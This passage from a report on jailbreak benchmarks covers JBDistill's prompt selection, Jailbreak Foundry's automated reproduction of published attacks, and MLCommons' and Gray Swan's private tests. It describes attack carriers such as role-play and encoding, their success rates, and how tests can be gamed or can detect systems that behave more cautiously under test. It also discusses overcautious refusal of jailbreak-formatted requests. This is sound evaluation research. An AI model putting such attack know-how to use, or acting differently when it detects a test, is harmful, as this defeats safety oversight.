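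An imperfect match can still be useful if testers have a model they know has seen neither set. Suppose that model's ASR is 12% on the old prompts and 22% on the new ones, while the ASR of the model under test rises from 10% to 30%. About 10 points of the 20-point rise could then be due to harder prompts, and the other 10 or so might come from exposure to the old ones. Wedd attempted this calculation, which assumes that harder prompts affect both models equally. That assumption is more plausible when the sets are closely matched and the correction is small.

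The sets also need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in ASR from 10% to 20% at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 200 independent prompts in each set. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the number is about 680. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, and AdvBench has about 200 without its near-copies. A matched comparison using either one could detect a large effect of exposure but would often miss a fall as small as those in the maths study.

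## Generating a new test set automatically

Writing matched prompts by hand, as the GSM1k team did with maths problems, is slow, and the builder of a jailbreak test would have to repeat the work whenever the prompts leaked. Software can do much of this work, either by using existing attacks to generate new prompts or by turning newly published attacks into code that a benchmark can run.

### How Jailbreak Distillation builds a test

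In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University describe a method for generating prompts, which they call JBDistill. It works as follows:

1. Collect seed prompts. The team used 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. Choose a few development models, which help to build the test. The team used four small open models, two from the Llama family and one each from Gemma and OLMo.
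3. Run existing attacks on every seed. This produces a large pool of candidate attack prompts, each paired with its seed. The team built one test from four attacks that use a single message and another from four that use a whole conversation.
4. Try the candidates on the development models and have a judge record which ones succeed.
5. Select prompts from the pool by a fixed rule. The team's main tests contained 500.
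6. Send the selected prompts to evaluation models that played no part in the earlier steps.

JBDistill holds out models rather than prompts. It selects prompts that succeeded against development models, so the test would overstate how vulnerable those models are. The main comparison used ten evaluation models, and a wider one used 13, including GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI.

Seven of the 13 evaluation models are relatives of the development models, such as larger or newer versions. This seems to have little effect on the results. When the team rebuilt the test without any Llama or Gemma development models, the attack success rate (ASR) on four evaluation models from the missing family fell by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

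Every evaluation model receives the same prompts, which makes the scores easier to compare than if the attack software searched for new prompts against each model. The builder also runs the search only once, which can save considerable computing time. The preparation for one of the attacks would have taken over seven days on a data-centre chip even at half its published length, so the team cut it short.

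### Four measures of a test set

Zhang and colleagues propose four measures for comparing test sets. The first is effectiveness, the average ASR across the evaluation models:

effectiveness = sum of the models' ASRs / number of models

A test can be effective without showing which models are safer, so they also measure separability. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for each model's ASR by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the rate on many random resamples of the results. They then count the pairs of models whose intervals do not overlap:

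separability = pairs with non-overlapping intervals / all pairs

Ten models make 45 pairs. Requiring non-overlapping intervals is a strict criterion, because two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. But the intervals will be too narrow if the resampling treats prompts made from the same seed as independent.

The other two measures show how widely the test ranges over the seeds:

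coverage = seeds with at least one prompt in the test / all seeds

versatility = average over models of (seeds with at least one successful prompt / all seeds)

Versatility cannot be higher than coverage, since an attack cannot succeed on a request that the test leaves out.

### Rules for selecting prompts

Suppose a builder has three seed requests (A, B and C), four development models (1 to 4) and seven candidate prompts, and wants a test set of five prompts.

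| Candidate | Seed | Development models on which it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A2 | A | 1, 2, 3 |
| A3 | A | 1, 2, 4 |
| B1 | B | 1, 2, 3 |
| B2 | B | 1, 2 |
| B3 | B | 4 |
| C1 | C | 4 |

Ranking by success takes the prompts that succeed on the most models, whatever their seed, and breaks ties at random. It selects A1, A2, A3, B1 and B2, leaving out request C.

Choosing the best prompt per request means going through the seed requests in rounds and adding one prompt for each. The prompt added is the one that succeeds on the most models not yet jailbroken by the prompts already chosen for that request. The first round gives A1, B1 and C1. In the second round, A2 and A3 tie because A1 already succeeds on every model, and the builder might take A2. For request B, only model 4 has not been jailbroken, so the builder takes B3, which succeeds on it, even though B2 succeeds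 on more models overall.

Combined selection takes the most successful prompt for each seed (A1, B1 and C1) and fills the remaining places with the most successful prompts left, A2 and A3.

| Rule | Success rate on the development models | Coverage | Versatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by success | 15/20 = 75% | 2/3 = 67% | 7/12 = 58% |
| Best per request | 12/20 = 60% | 3/3 = 100% | 9/12 = 75% |
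| Combined | 14/20 = 70% | 3/3 = 100% | 8/12 = 67% |

Under ranking by success, at least one attack succeeds for two of the three requests on each of models 1, 2 and 3, but for only one request on model 4, which gives the 7/12.

### Effectiveness against separability

The real results for single-message attacks follow the same pattern. For comparison, the table includes WildJailbreaks, an existing public collection of attack prompts.

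| Test set | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 75.6% | 18.4% | 100% |
| WildJailbreaks | 63.2% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| JBDistill, random selection | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 95% |
| JBDistill, rank by success | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| JBDistill, best per request | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 100% |
| JBDistill, combined | 80.3% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 100% |

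A little over half of the rise from 18.4% to 81.8% comes from using attacks, since plain HarmBench requests contain none and a random selection from the pool reaches 53.1%. The rest comes from selecting the successful attacks. WildJailbreaks, at 63.2%, is a fairer comparison than plain HarmBench.

Ranking by success also left versatility almost unchanged from random selection (66.9% and 66.7%). More of the prompts succeeded, but they did not reveal a weakness on more of the requests. The ranking dropped 45 of the 200 seeds and replaced them with more prompts for requests that were easier to get answered. Combined selection avoids this and lowers effectiveness by only 1.5 points.

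Separability falls when nearly every attack succeeds, because the models' scores are then close together. This is saturation at the unsafe end of the scale, and it makes a test as uninformative as one that every model passes. One of the ten evaluation models has a defence called circuit breakers, which disrupts the internal activity that leads to harmful answers, and its ASR was only 7.0%. The overall ASR was 81.8%, so the other nine must have averaged about 90%. Two of them, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, had ASRs of 90.2% and 93.8%. Their 95% Wilson intervals on 500 prompts overlap, so by this measure the test cannot separate them.

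Ranking by success separated 32 of the 45 pairs of models, and choosing the best prompt for each request separated 38. The difference is modest, because each model belongs to nine pairs and a shift in one model's score could account for all six of the additional pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe choosing the best prompt per request as the rule that favours separability, but random selection separated 39 pairs.

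The trade-off also did not appear in the tests that used whole conversations. Choosing the best per request separated only 28 pairs, the fewest of any rule, while combined selection had both the highest effectiveness (78.1%) and the highest separability (36 pairs). The toy example suggests that choosing prompts that succeed against models not yet jailbroken can even out the models' scores. With A2 as the tie-break, the best-per-request test succeeds on three of its five prompts for every development model, so all four look equally safe, whereas ranking by success gives rates of 100%, 100%, 60% and 40%.

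### Why 81.8% is not a risk estimate

With the same ten models, seeds and attacks, JBDistill produced an average attack success rate (ASR) of 53.1% or 81.8%, depending only on how the builder selected the prompts. The higher figure therefore measures how well the test provokes failures, not how often jailbreak attempts succeed in ordinary use. The 53.1% doesn't measure everyday risk either, because it averages over prompts generated by attack software, and nobody knows how closely those resemble the prompts people send.

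Selecting prompts that succeed also selects for the judge's mistakes. If the judge tends to mark harmless answers to a prompt as harmful, that prompt looks successful on several development models and is more likely to enter the test. The same judge then scores the evaluation models and probably repeats the error. In a check on 100 of the multi-message conversations, the judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 98. This is reassuring, but a random sample of conversations can miss errors that selection concentrates. Having people review the answers to the selected prompts would be a better check.

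The model with circuit breakers has an ASR of 7.0%, far below 90%, but this score also needs careful interpretation. JBDistill builds its prompts against undefended development models, so 7.0% is only a lower bound on the ASR that someone who studied the defence could achieve. Peng and colleagues note that people publicly broke this defence within hours of its release.

The test also contains no harmless prompts, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot reveal needless refusals.

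### Renewal and leakage

When a test set leaks, the builder can rerun the process with different random choices, more attacks or newer development models. Zhang and colleagues present this as a remedy for contamination because it takes little human effort. The argument is reasonable, but they did not measure whether a renewed test resists leakage.

In their closest experiment, they built a second test that shared no prompts with the first and compared how the two tests ranked the ten evaluation models. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.822, so 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. The ranking is fairly stable from one draw to the next, which matters when comparing versions of a test.

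However, none of the ten models could have trained on the first set, because the researchers had only just made it. Both sets were equally new to every model, so the experiment could not test whether leakage gives models an advantage or whether renewing the test set removes it.

A tester could check the effect of renewal directly by training one of two copies of a model to refuse the prompts in the original set, then running both copies on that set, a renewed set, and prompts from an attack family that appears in neither. If the trained copy did much better than the untrained copy on the original set but no better on the renewed one, renewal would have removed the benefit of having seen the old prompts. If the trained copy did better on both sets but not on the new family, the renewed set would still exaggerate how robust the model is to attacks in general.

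In the rapid response experiment by Peng and colleagues, a guard trained on imitations of known jailbreaks blocked nearly all new prompts that used the same strategies, and generating more imitations of each example made it much better. A developer who gets hold of 500 prompts from an old test could likewise generate many imitations to train on, and would probably do very well on a renewed test built with the same attacks.

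The seeds also stay the same unless the builder replaces them. All 200 have been public since HarmBench's release in 2024, so a developer can train a model on them without seeing a JBDistill prompt. Golchin and Wetter found that HarmBench, like AdvBench, relies too heavily on openly alarming language. That language may remain intact if an attack places the request inside a story, though an attack that rewords the request may remove some of it. JBDistill accepts any seeds, so a builder could write new ones for each version. This would bring back some of the manual work the method is meant to avoid, but 200 short requests are much easier to write than 500 working attacks.

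### New wording and new attack families

Rerunning the same attacks produces prompts with new wording, but they still disguise the request in the same general ways. The new test set can therefore show whether a model has merely memorised the old prompts, but it gives little evidence about attack families the builder did not include.

Piet and colleagues' detector, which was retrained weekly, kept up with gradual changes in jailbreaks but missed most of the successful attacks from two new families.

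JBDistill has this gap. Zhang and colleagues chose attacks that produce readable prompts so that people could learn from the results. Every test built from those attacks will therefore contain few or no prompts that are encoded or look like gibberish. A model could do well on every version and still be easy to jailbreak with an encoded request.

Adding a recently published attack to a test set does not necessarily add a new family of attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks independently by search strategy and by carrier. The search strategy is how an attack arrives at a prompt, for example by making one attempt, trying many random variants, or revising the prompt after each refusal. The carrier is how the finished prompt packages the request, for example as a story, as formal text such as code, or in an encoding.

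A guard that screens single prompts receives only the carrier. If a new attack searches more cleverly but still produces role-play, its prompts may resemble those that a guard trained on role-play has already seen. A builder who wants to test a guard on a new family therefore needs a new carrier. A new search strategy can still matter for the model behind the guard, because it may find a role-play prompt that works where earlier ones failed.

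Fang and colleagues sorted 30 published attacks by four search strategies and five carriers. The attacks cover only 12 of the 20 possible combinations, and 22 of the 30 attacks use obfuscation or a contextual setting such as fiction. Published attacks are therefore an uneven sample of what is possible. A test builder could use such a grid to check whether an updated test covers a combination that had no attacks or only adds to one that already had many.

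### Turning published attacks into code

Researchers publish new attacks faster than benchmark builders can add them. Each paper comes with its own software, data and judge, or no code at all, so an engineer may need weeks to fit the attack into a shared benchmark. Until then, the benchmark doesn't measure how well models resist that attack.

Jailbreak Foundry, from researchers in Shanghai, Beijing and Melbourne, automates this step. It has three parts: a library of code that all attacks share, a group of AI agents that turn a paper into a module for the library, and an evaluator that runs every module under the same conditions. The agents work in this order:

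1. A planner, which is a language model, reads the paper and any official code. It writes a detailed specification of the attack.
2. A coder, a second model, writes the module and checks that it runs.
3. An auditor, a third model from another company, compares the module with the specification line by line, without running it, and lists any departures.
4. The coder makes corrections and the auditor checks again, until the auditor finds nothing wrong or a fixed number of rounds has passed.
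5. The system runs the module under the conditions in the original paper, as far as possible with the same requests, target model and judge. It compares the ASR with the published one.
6. If the new ASR is more than 10 points too low, another coding agent gets one chance to repair the module. The system keeps the repair unless it makes the gap worse.

The process took 28 minutes per attack on average and 96 minutes at most. It was this quick partly because the library already handles routine work such as querying models and recording results. On average, shared code makes up 82.5% of the code an attack needs to run.

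An earlier system, *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), also finds and implements attacks from recent papers, but it keeps only those that succeed more than 30% of the time on a validation set. That filter suits someone who wants working attacks. Jailbreak Foundry compares its results with the published ASR, which is more useful for a benchmark because a lower result can reveal a badly copied attack.

### How faithful the copies are

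Across the 30 attacks, the reproduced ASR was on average only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published one, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The average absolute gap was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. Eighteen of the attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than 10.

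The repair step also corrects only attacks that come out too weak, not those that come out too strong. It improved the average gap of the six worst attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points, which adds about 1.7 points to the average over all 30. Without it, that average would have been roughly −1.5. Four of the 30 attacks exceeded the published rate by more than 10 points. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest increase partly to better handling of failed attempts, so that module is a stronger version of the published attack.

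In a safety test, making an attack too weak is more worrying than making it too strong, because it makes models look safer than they are. This error is more common when the original researchers have not released their code. The published rates imply that, on average, the 22 attacks with official code scored 2.0 points too high, while the eight built from the paper alone scored 4.5 points too low.

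In a separate experiment, Fang and colleagues built five attacks both with and without the official code. The average ASR was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one complicated attack that uses several messages, the code raised ASR by 48.6 points. A benchmark that included the weaker version would have greatly understated the danger from that attack.

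Two attacks with the same ASR can work differently, so the team also compared four modules with the original code by hand. They scored each module on eight points, such as its main steps and stopping rule. All four passed, with scores between 12 and 16 out of 16, and the differences were minor, such as a changed default setting. The team did not check the other 26 attacks this way.

### Attacks that appear after a benchmark's release

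Of the 30 attacks, 26 date from May 2024 or later, so HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which were already public by then, could not have included them at release. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 on ten models, using requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge.

The results show that an older set of attacks would miss weaknesses that newer attacks expose. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completely resisted two attacks from late 2023, but an attack from October 2025 succeeded 94% of the time. On average, the 30 attacks succeeded against it 29.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, had an average attack success rate of only 9.1% and completely resisted half the attacks, but one from February 2025 succeeded 82% of the time.

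An attack's age does not reliably predict its strength, since one from June 2025 also failed every time against GPT-5.1. The effect of a carrier also varied by model. Attacks that package the request as code or other formal text succeeded 65.2% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B. An evaluator therefore cannot keep a test current by adding whichever new attack did best on some other model.

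Fang and colleagues' paper leaves a continuously updated benchmark to future work, but their software now includes a first version. The *Jailbreak Foundry* page on PyPI describes a pipeline that searches for jailbreak papers, by default from the last 14 days. It picks out suitable attacks, builds and tests the modules, and reports their success rates. Researchers can also submit their own attacks to a public leaderboard.

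This can shorten the delay between an attack's publication and its inclusion in a test from weeks to hours, but it cannot help with attacks that people keep private. The system handles only text attacks that do not need access to a model's internals, and an attack that does not fit the shared library still needs an engineer. Developers can read the same papers, so they may have trained a model on an attack before the benchmark runs it.

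Jailbreak Foundry's standard test also keeps AdvBench's requests, including their near-copies and alarming language. It updates the attacks but reuses these seeds. The JBDistill experiments reused both seeds and attacks, and changed only the wording. A builder could combine the two methods by giving JBDistill new seeds and applying Jailbreak Foundry's latest attack modules to them. Neither team tried this, so it is unknown how well such a test would separate models or how long it would stay useful.

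## Keeping the test prompts private

A newly generated test can still resemble a model's training data if the developer trained on the same public seeds and published attacks. Another approach is private administration, in which an independent organisation holds the prompts, runs the test itself and gives developers only the results.

### Who sees what in AILuminate

AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, works this way. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 24,000 English prompts from three main suppliers. MLCommons owns the prompts, and its contracts forbid the suppliers from licensing them to anyone else. MLCommons randomly divided the prompts into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts for each of twelve harm categories.

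Half of the prompts imitate naive users who ask for harmful material outright. The other half imitate users who know a little about safeguards and add misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker, so AILuminate on its own is only a mild test of resistance to jailbreaks.

Developers can use the practice prompts while they work on a system, and MLCommons uses the official ones to grade it. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four versions of the test:

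| Version | Prompts | Judge | Can the developer publish the result under MLCommons' name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | An open model such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 from the practice set | An open model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 from the practice set | MLCommons' private judge | No |
| Official | 12,000 from the hidden set | MLCommons' private judge | Yes |

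Only a tenth of the AILuminate practice set is openly available, and developers can request the rest. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a developer receives a grade report after an official test, but not a list of the prompts that the system failed.

MLCommons grades a system by dividing its share of harmful answers by that of a reference system, which MLCommons chooses from the safest small open models. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns a "Very Good", up to 1.5 a "Good", and up to 3 a "Fair". The top grade, "Excellent", instead requires harmful answers to no more than 0.1% of prompts, or 12 in 12,000.

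Such broad grades also reveal less about the hidden prompts than exact scores would. If a developer changes a system and its ratio falls from 1.4 to 0.6, the grade stays "Good". The developer therefore can't use such small changes to fit the system to the test. The Ladder similarly keeps small improvements off a leaderboard.

### How hidden prompts get out

For an official AILuminate test, the model must be available through a hosting service or an API (an interface that lets software send it prompts). The company that runs the model therefore receives the prompts in readable form. If it logs them and later trains a model on the logs, the test prompts accidentally become training data. MLCommons warns against recording prompts for this reason.

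Every official run includes all 12,000 prompts, so a single logged run can expose the entire set. MLCommons could instead send each system a random tenth of the prompts, but the results would be less precise. For a system that gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts, the 95% margin of error would grow from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. Ten logged runs at the same company would still expose about 65% of the set.

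Sending thousands of harmful prompts to a commercial model can also trigger the provider's defences against abuse. MLCommons therefore makes direct agreements with providers, as its *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) explains. The agreements prevent the provider from blocking the test, but they may also let it recognise test traffic, which a dishonest provider could handle more cautiously. AILuminate's rules require the advertised system to have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the tested one, and a developer who breaks them risks a permanent ban. Ghosh and colleagues mention technical checks and periodic declarations from developers as ways to enforce this requirement.

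With an open-weight model, testers can avoid the developer's servers. Maple and colleagues give control over data retention as one reason for limiting the jailbreak benchmark to such models. They chose the models from the catalogue of Together AI, a company that hosts models for others, rather than running them entirely on their own machines. This kept the prompts away from the models' developers but gave Together AI access to them. It also made the benchmark depend on the company's catalogue, and two of the ten selected models dropped out when the catalogue changed.

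Prompts can also leak through people. MLCommons plans to supplement its contracted suppliers with volunteers from member organisations and authenticated members of the public. A wider group should write more varied prompts, but more people will have seen part of the hidden test. Contributors will have to qualify first, and MLCommons will record who wrote each prompt, which should at least make a leak easier to trace.

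Testers sometimes disclose part of a test deliberately. In version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons privately described its attacks to the owners of the systems it had tested. This is responsible and follows normal practice in computer security, where researchers give a company time to fix a weakness before they publish it. However, a later test that reuses those attacks will no longer be new to those owners.

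Ghosh and colleagues published a checklist of precautions with AILuminate 1.0. They said they were not searching the internet for leaked test prompts, but would periodically add new prompts and compare results on old and new ones. MLCommons wrote reserve prompts for this comparison. The comparison is the better precaution because a web search won't find prompts in a company's private logs.

### Comparing practice and official scores

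AILuminate's two prompt sets are unusually well suited to measuring the effect of exposure. MLCommons drew both sets at random from one pool, so any difference between them before release is due to chance. Haimes and colleagues, by contrast, had to use statistical tests to check that their new questions matched the public ones.

The sets are also large. If a system gives harmful answers to about 5% of prompts, a difference of 0.6 percentage points between the two sets would be statistically significant, assuming the prompts are independent. Even a gain of one percentage point from training on the practice prompts would therefore probably be noticeable.

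MLCommons says it balanced the practice set and the hidden official set so that a system should score similarly on both, but it does not appear to have published both scores for any system. It asks developers to get in touch if their official grade is very different from their practice grade, so it may know of some discrepancies. Publishing the scores would not reveal the hidden prompts.

Equal scores on the practice and official sets would not prove that exposure made no difference. MLCommons allowed suppliers to write several variants of one seed, and a random split will put some variants in each set unless someone keeps them together. Training on the practice set could then improve official scores too. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar spillover with a reasoning test. The practice set's licence prohibits training on it, but according to the checklist, MLCommons had no signed agreements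 with developers prohibiting this.

### The resilience gap

AILuminate's grades mostly describe how a system handles fairly direct requests. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, added deliberate jailbreaks in version 0.5 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark. They sent each system plain seeds from the practice set, reworked the seeds with jailbreak attacks, and sent those as well. They then calculated a resilience gap:

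resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain seeds − share of safe answers to attack prompts

Across 39 text systems, the share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. Twenty-nine systems dropped by one grade and six by two. MLCommons did not name the systems because the release was a draft meant mainly to test the method.

Version 0.7, in February 2026, was a classification of attacks rather than a new test. It sorts single-message attacks into eight categories and 17 more specific mechanisms. Version 1.0 followed in October 2026. It uses 12 attacks, with at least one from each category, but Maple and colleagues excluded one attack from the results because of a problem with the judge. This left no results for one category, content framing and deception.

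The eight systems in version 1.0 are all open-weight models. Maple and colleagues ranked the available models by downloads over the previous month and took at most one from each company in each of two size classes. The smaller class, which has up to 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), contains Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The larger class contains DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

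With the plain seeds, 11.08% of answers were harmful, so 88.92% were safe. With the attack prompts, 18.65% were harmful and 81.35% were safe. The resilience gap is therefore 88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points.

That average combines two very different groups. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the result for version 0.5. If all eight systems count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about −0.5 points, so on average the attacks did not make them less safe. Three small models are too few to support a general claim about size, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge.

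The gap also varied by category of harm. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. Models refuse plain requests on these subjects most reliably, so an attack has more refusals to overcome. For sexual content, the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67%, but this could easily be chance, because the first figure comes from only 39 harmful answers out of 192 and has a 95% Wilson interval of about 15% to 27%.

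A system can have a small gap and still be unsafe. One that gives harmful answers 20% of the time with or without an attack has a gap of zero, but it is much less safe than one whose rate rises from 1% to 6% under attack, a gap of five points. MLCommons therefore bases its jailbreak grade on the rate under attack and uses the gap to show how much the attacks contributed to that rate.

The gap can also be misleading if the judge's error rates differ between plain and attacked prompts. Suppose 95% of a system's answers are safe in both cases, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers to plain prompts and 12% of the safe answers to attacked ones. The measured gap would be 0.95 × 7, or about 6.7 points, even though the attacks had no effect. Maple and colleagues say that answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge, so such a difference is plausible. If the judge's error rates were the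 same in both cases, its mistakes would instead shrink the measured gap, to less than half the true one at the error rates from the human-labelled sample.

### How much of the jailbreak test is new

MLCommons keeps the attack prompts for version 1.0 secret, but much of what went into them could be familiar to a developer:

| Part of the test | What a developer could already know |
|---|---|
| Seeds | All of them come from the practice set, which developers can request |
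| Attacks | All of them come from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, but MLCommons does not say which ones it chose |
| Finished attack prompts | Nothing, unless they leaked |
| Judge | The scoring rules, but not the models or settings |

If the open tenth of the practice set is a random sample, about 26 of the 264 seeds are freely available online. A developer who has requested the full practice set has all 264, mixed in with nearly 12,000 others. The next version, 1.1, will take its seeds from the official set instead.

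The secrecy therefore mainly prevents a developer from training on the exact prompts. It does much less to prevent training on the same well-known attacks, which a developer has good reason to do to make a model safer. A good result on version 1.0 is evidence that a system resists new prompts made with known attacks, but it is little evidence about new attack families.

Some attacks use a language model to write their prompts, and MLCommons intended to exclude any such model from the systems under test. After running the benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that one attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models tested. They had also used Qwen when choosing the settings for each attack. This could make Qwen look less safe, because the testers had partly fitted the attacks to it, whereas leaked prompts usually make a system look safer.

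Maple and colleagues kept Qwen in the results and calculated how much removing the affected attack could lower its rate of harmful answers. If R is the rate across all eleven attacks, the largest possible reduction is (1 − R)/10, which would occur only if the affected attack had succeeded every time. For example, if R were 30%, the rate could fall by at most 7 percentage points, to 23%. They report that even the largest reduction would not change Qwen's grade. The calculation does not cover the possible bias from using Qwen to choose settings for the other ten attacks.

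The other two models used to choose settings were Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1, older relatives of three of the tested models. Two of those three, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer harmful answers under attack than without it. So choosing settings that worked on an older relative did not ensure that the attacks worked on the tested model.

### Systems that look safer under attack

Kimi K2.6 also had a negative resilience gap, bringing the total to three of the eight systems. In version 0.5, none of the 39 text systems did better under attack overall, though one of the five systems that also accepted images did. Goel and colleagues' chart also shows that nearly every individual attack on the text systems made at least one of them safer.

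One explanation is a superficial fix that makes a model refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Such a model can refuse a role-play version of a request but comply with the plain version. Secret prompts cannot reveal this weakness if they all use familiar jailbreak formats.

Another possibility is that the model did not understand the prompt. A model that cannot decode an encoded request can give a confused and harmless answer, but a more capable model might decode the request and comply. Encoding attacks were among the least successful in the results for version 1.0, which may be because models could not decode the prompts rather than because their safeguards were good.

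The judge may also have misread the answers. A harmful answer in code can look harmless to a judge that fails to decode it.

How MLCommons chose the seeds could also make negative gaps more likely. Each seed, in its plain form, had already drawn a harmful answer from at least two of twelve systems, so the baseline was probably higher than for ordinary harmful requests. That leaves less room for an attack to raise it.

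Harmless requests in the same jailbreak formats, which already test for superficial fixes, would also help separate these explanations. A model that reacts to the format would refuse them, while one that could not understand the prompt would give a confused answer. If the model answered them normally, people could reread its answers to the harmful versions to look for mistakes by the judge. Maple and colleagues say that in future work they may test refusals caused by the format separately from those caused by the request. They also suggest that refusing prompts that look like jailbreaks may do little harm, since few people have a good reason to send them.

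### Gray Swan's private tests

Some private tests take their attacks from people who are trying to break current models, rather than from published papers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, had reported results from the company's own tests on 78 models as of early December 2026. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

Two of its tests measure how well safeguards resist jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. They include both single messages and longer conversations. The results give the chance that one attempt succeeds:

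| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Small differences between such low rates are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.4% and 2.3% at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 3,500 independent attempts on each model. About 290 attempts per model would be enough to distinguish 1.4% from 5.7%.

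The attacks come from public competitions in which people try to jailbreak unnamed models. Gray Swan has held 19 competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the one that ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

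Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of those successes are probably variations on a few ideas. A tester who drew attacks from the competition at random could therefore get many near-copies, like those in AdvBench, and would need to remove them or count each group as one.

Competition attacks are more likely to be new than attacks from papers, because people write them for current models and don't have to publish them. But they are not completely secret. The person who invented an attack can reuse it or tell others, and a company that hosts its own model may have received the attack during the competition. An attack's novelty therefore also depends on how soon Gray Swan tests models with it.

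### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Maple and colleagues discovered that Qwen had helped to build an attack. Nobody outside MLCommons could have pointed this out, because the choice of attacks is secret.

Even small questions can be hard for outsiders to settle. MLCommons describes the 1,200 public demo prompts as a sample of the official test, but Ghosh and colleagues say they come from the practice set. The first description is probably a mistake. If it were correct, a tenth of the hidden prompts would be public. Readers without access to the official set cannot check this by comparing it with the demo prompts.

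Mistakes in test items are common enough for this to matter. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong found as many as one in twenty of the benchmarks they checked to be invalid, apparently counting each question as a benchmark. According to *Why the Leaderboard Lies*, the research group Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its test of research-level mathematics, and released a corrected version in June 2026, after AI companies had already been citing scores on the test. Epoch's audit also supports private tests, since it shows that the people who hold the questions can find and correct their own errors, although everyone else had to wait for Epoch to check.

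Errors in a jailbreak test matter most when systems score well. Suppose one prompt in twenty asks for something harmless, and the judge counts any answer to it as harmful. A system that answered only those prompts would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%, several times GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on Gray Swan's chemical test. A developer could find and report the faulty prompts in a public test, but a developer who receives only a grade from a private test would see a safety problem that does not exist, and might respond by making the system refuse harmless requests more often.

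Readers also have to trust the organisation that holds the prompts. MLCommons is a non-profit whose participants include many AI companies. Staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA worked on version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark, and two of the eight tested models come from Google. Companies that sponsored AILuminate could choose to have their systems included in the first published results. Some people with access to the test may therefore work for companies whose products it grades. This is not evidence of unfairness, and the benchmark needs the expertise of people who build AI systems.

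MLCommons answers that its directors and officers have a legal duty to the organisation, that several outside suppliers wrote the prompts, and that companies have little or no long-term incentive to cheat. The last point is doubtful. Goel and colleagues argue that security benchmarks will encourage better defences because companies can use good results to gain a market advantage. That advantage also gives companies an incentive to cheat.

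Gray Swan has a different potential conflict because it sells services to the companies it tests. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers AI developers independent evaluations to cite when they release a model, and a continuous supply of successful attacks to help them design guards and train models. If those attacks resembled the ones in the public tracker, a customer's model would have an advantage over a competitor's. There is no evidence that this has happened, and Gray Swan has published an independence policy.

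### Controlled access and published error rates

Releasing every prompt is not the only way to make a test open to criticism. Maple and colleagues publish their method and summary results, and keep the material that would help an attacker or a developer who wanted to game the test:

| Material from version 1.0 | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Each system's overall grade and resilience gap | Everyone |
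| Results by category of harm or attack, averaged over all systems | Everyone |
| Scoring rules and the judge's error rates | Everyone |
| Attack prompts, code, answers and human labels | Authorised reviewers |
| The judge's models, instructions and settings | Authorised reviewers |
| Each system's results by category of harm or attack | Authorised reviewers |

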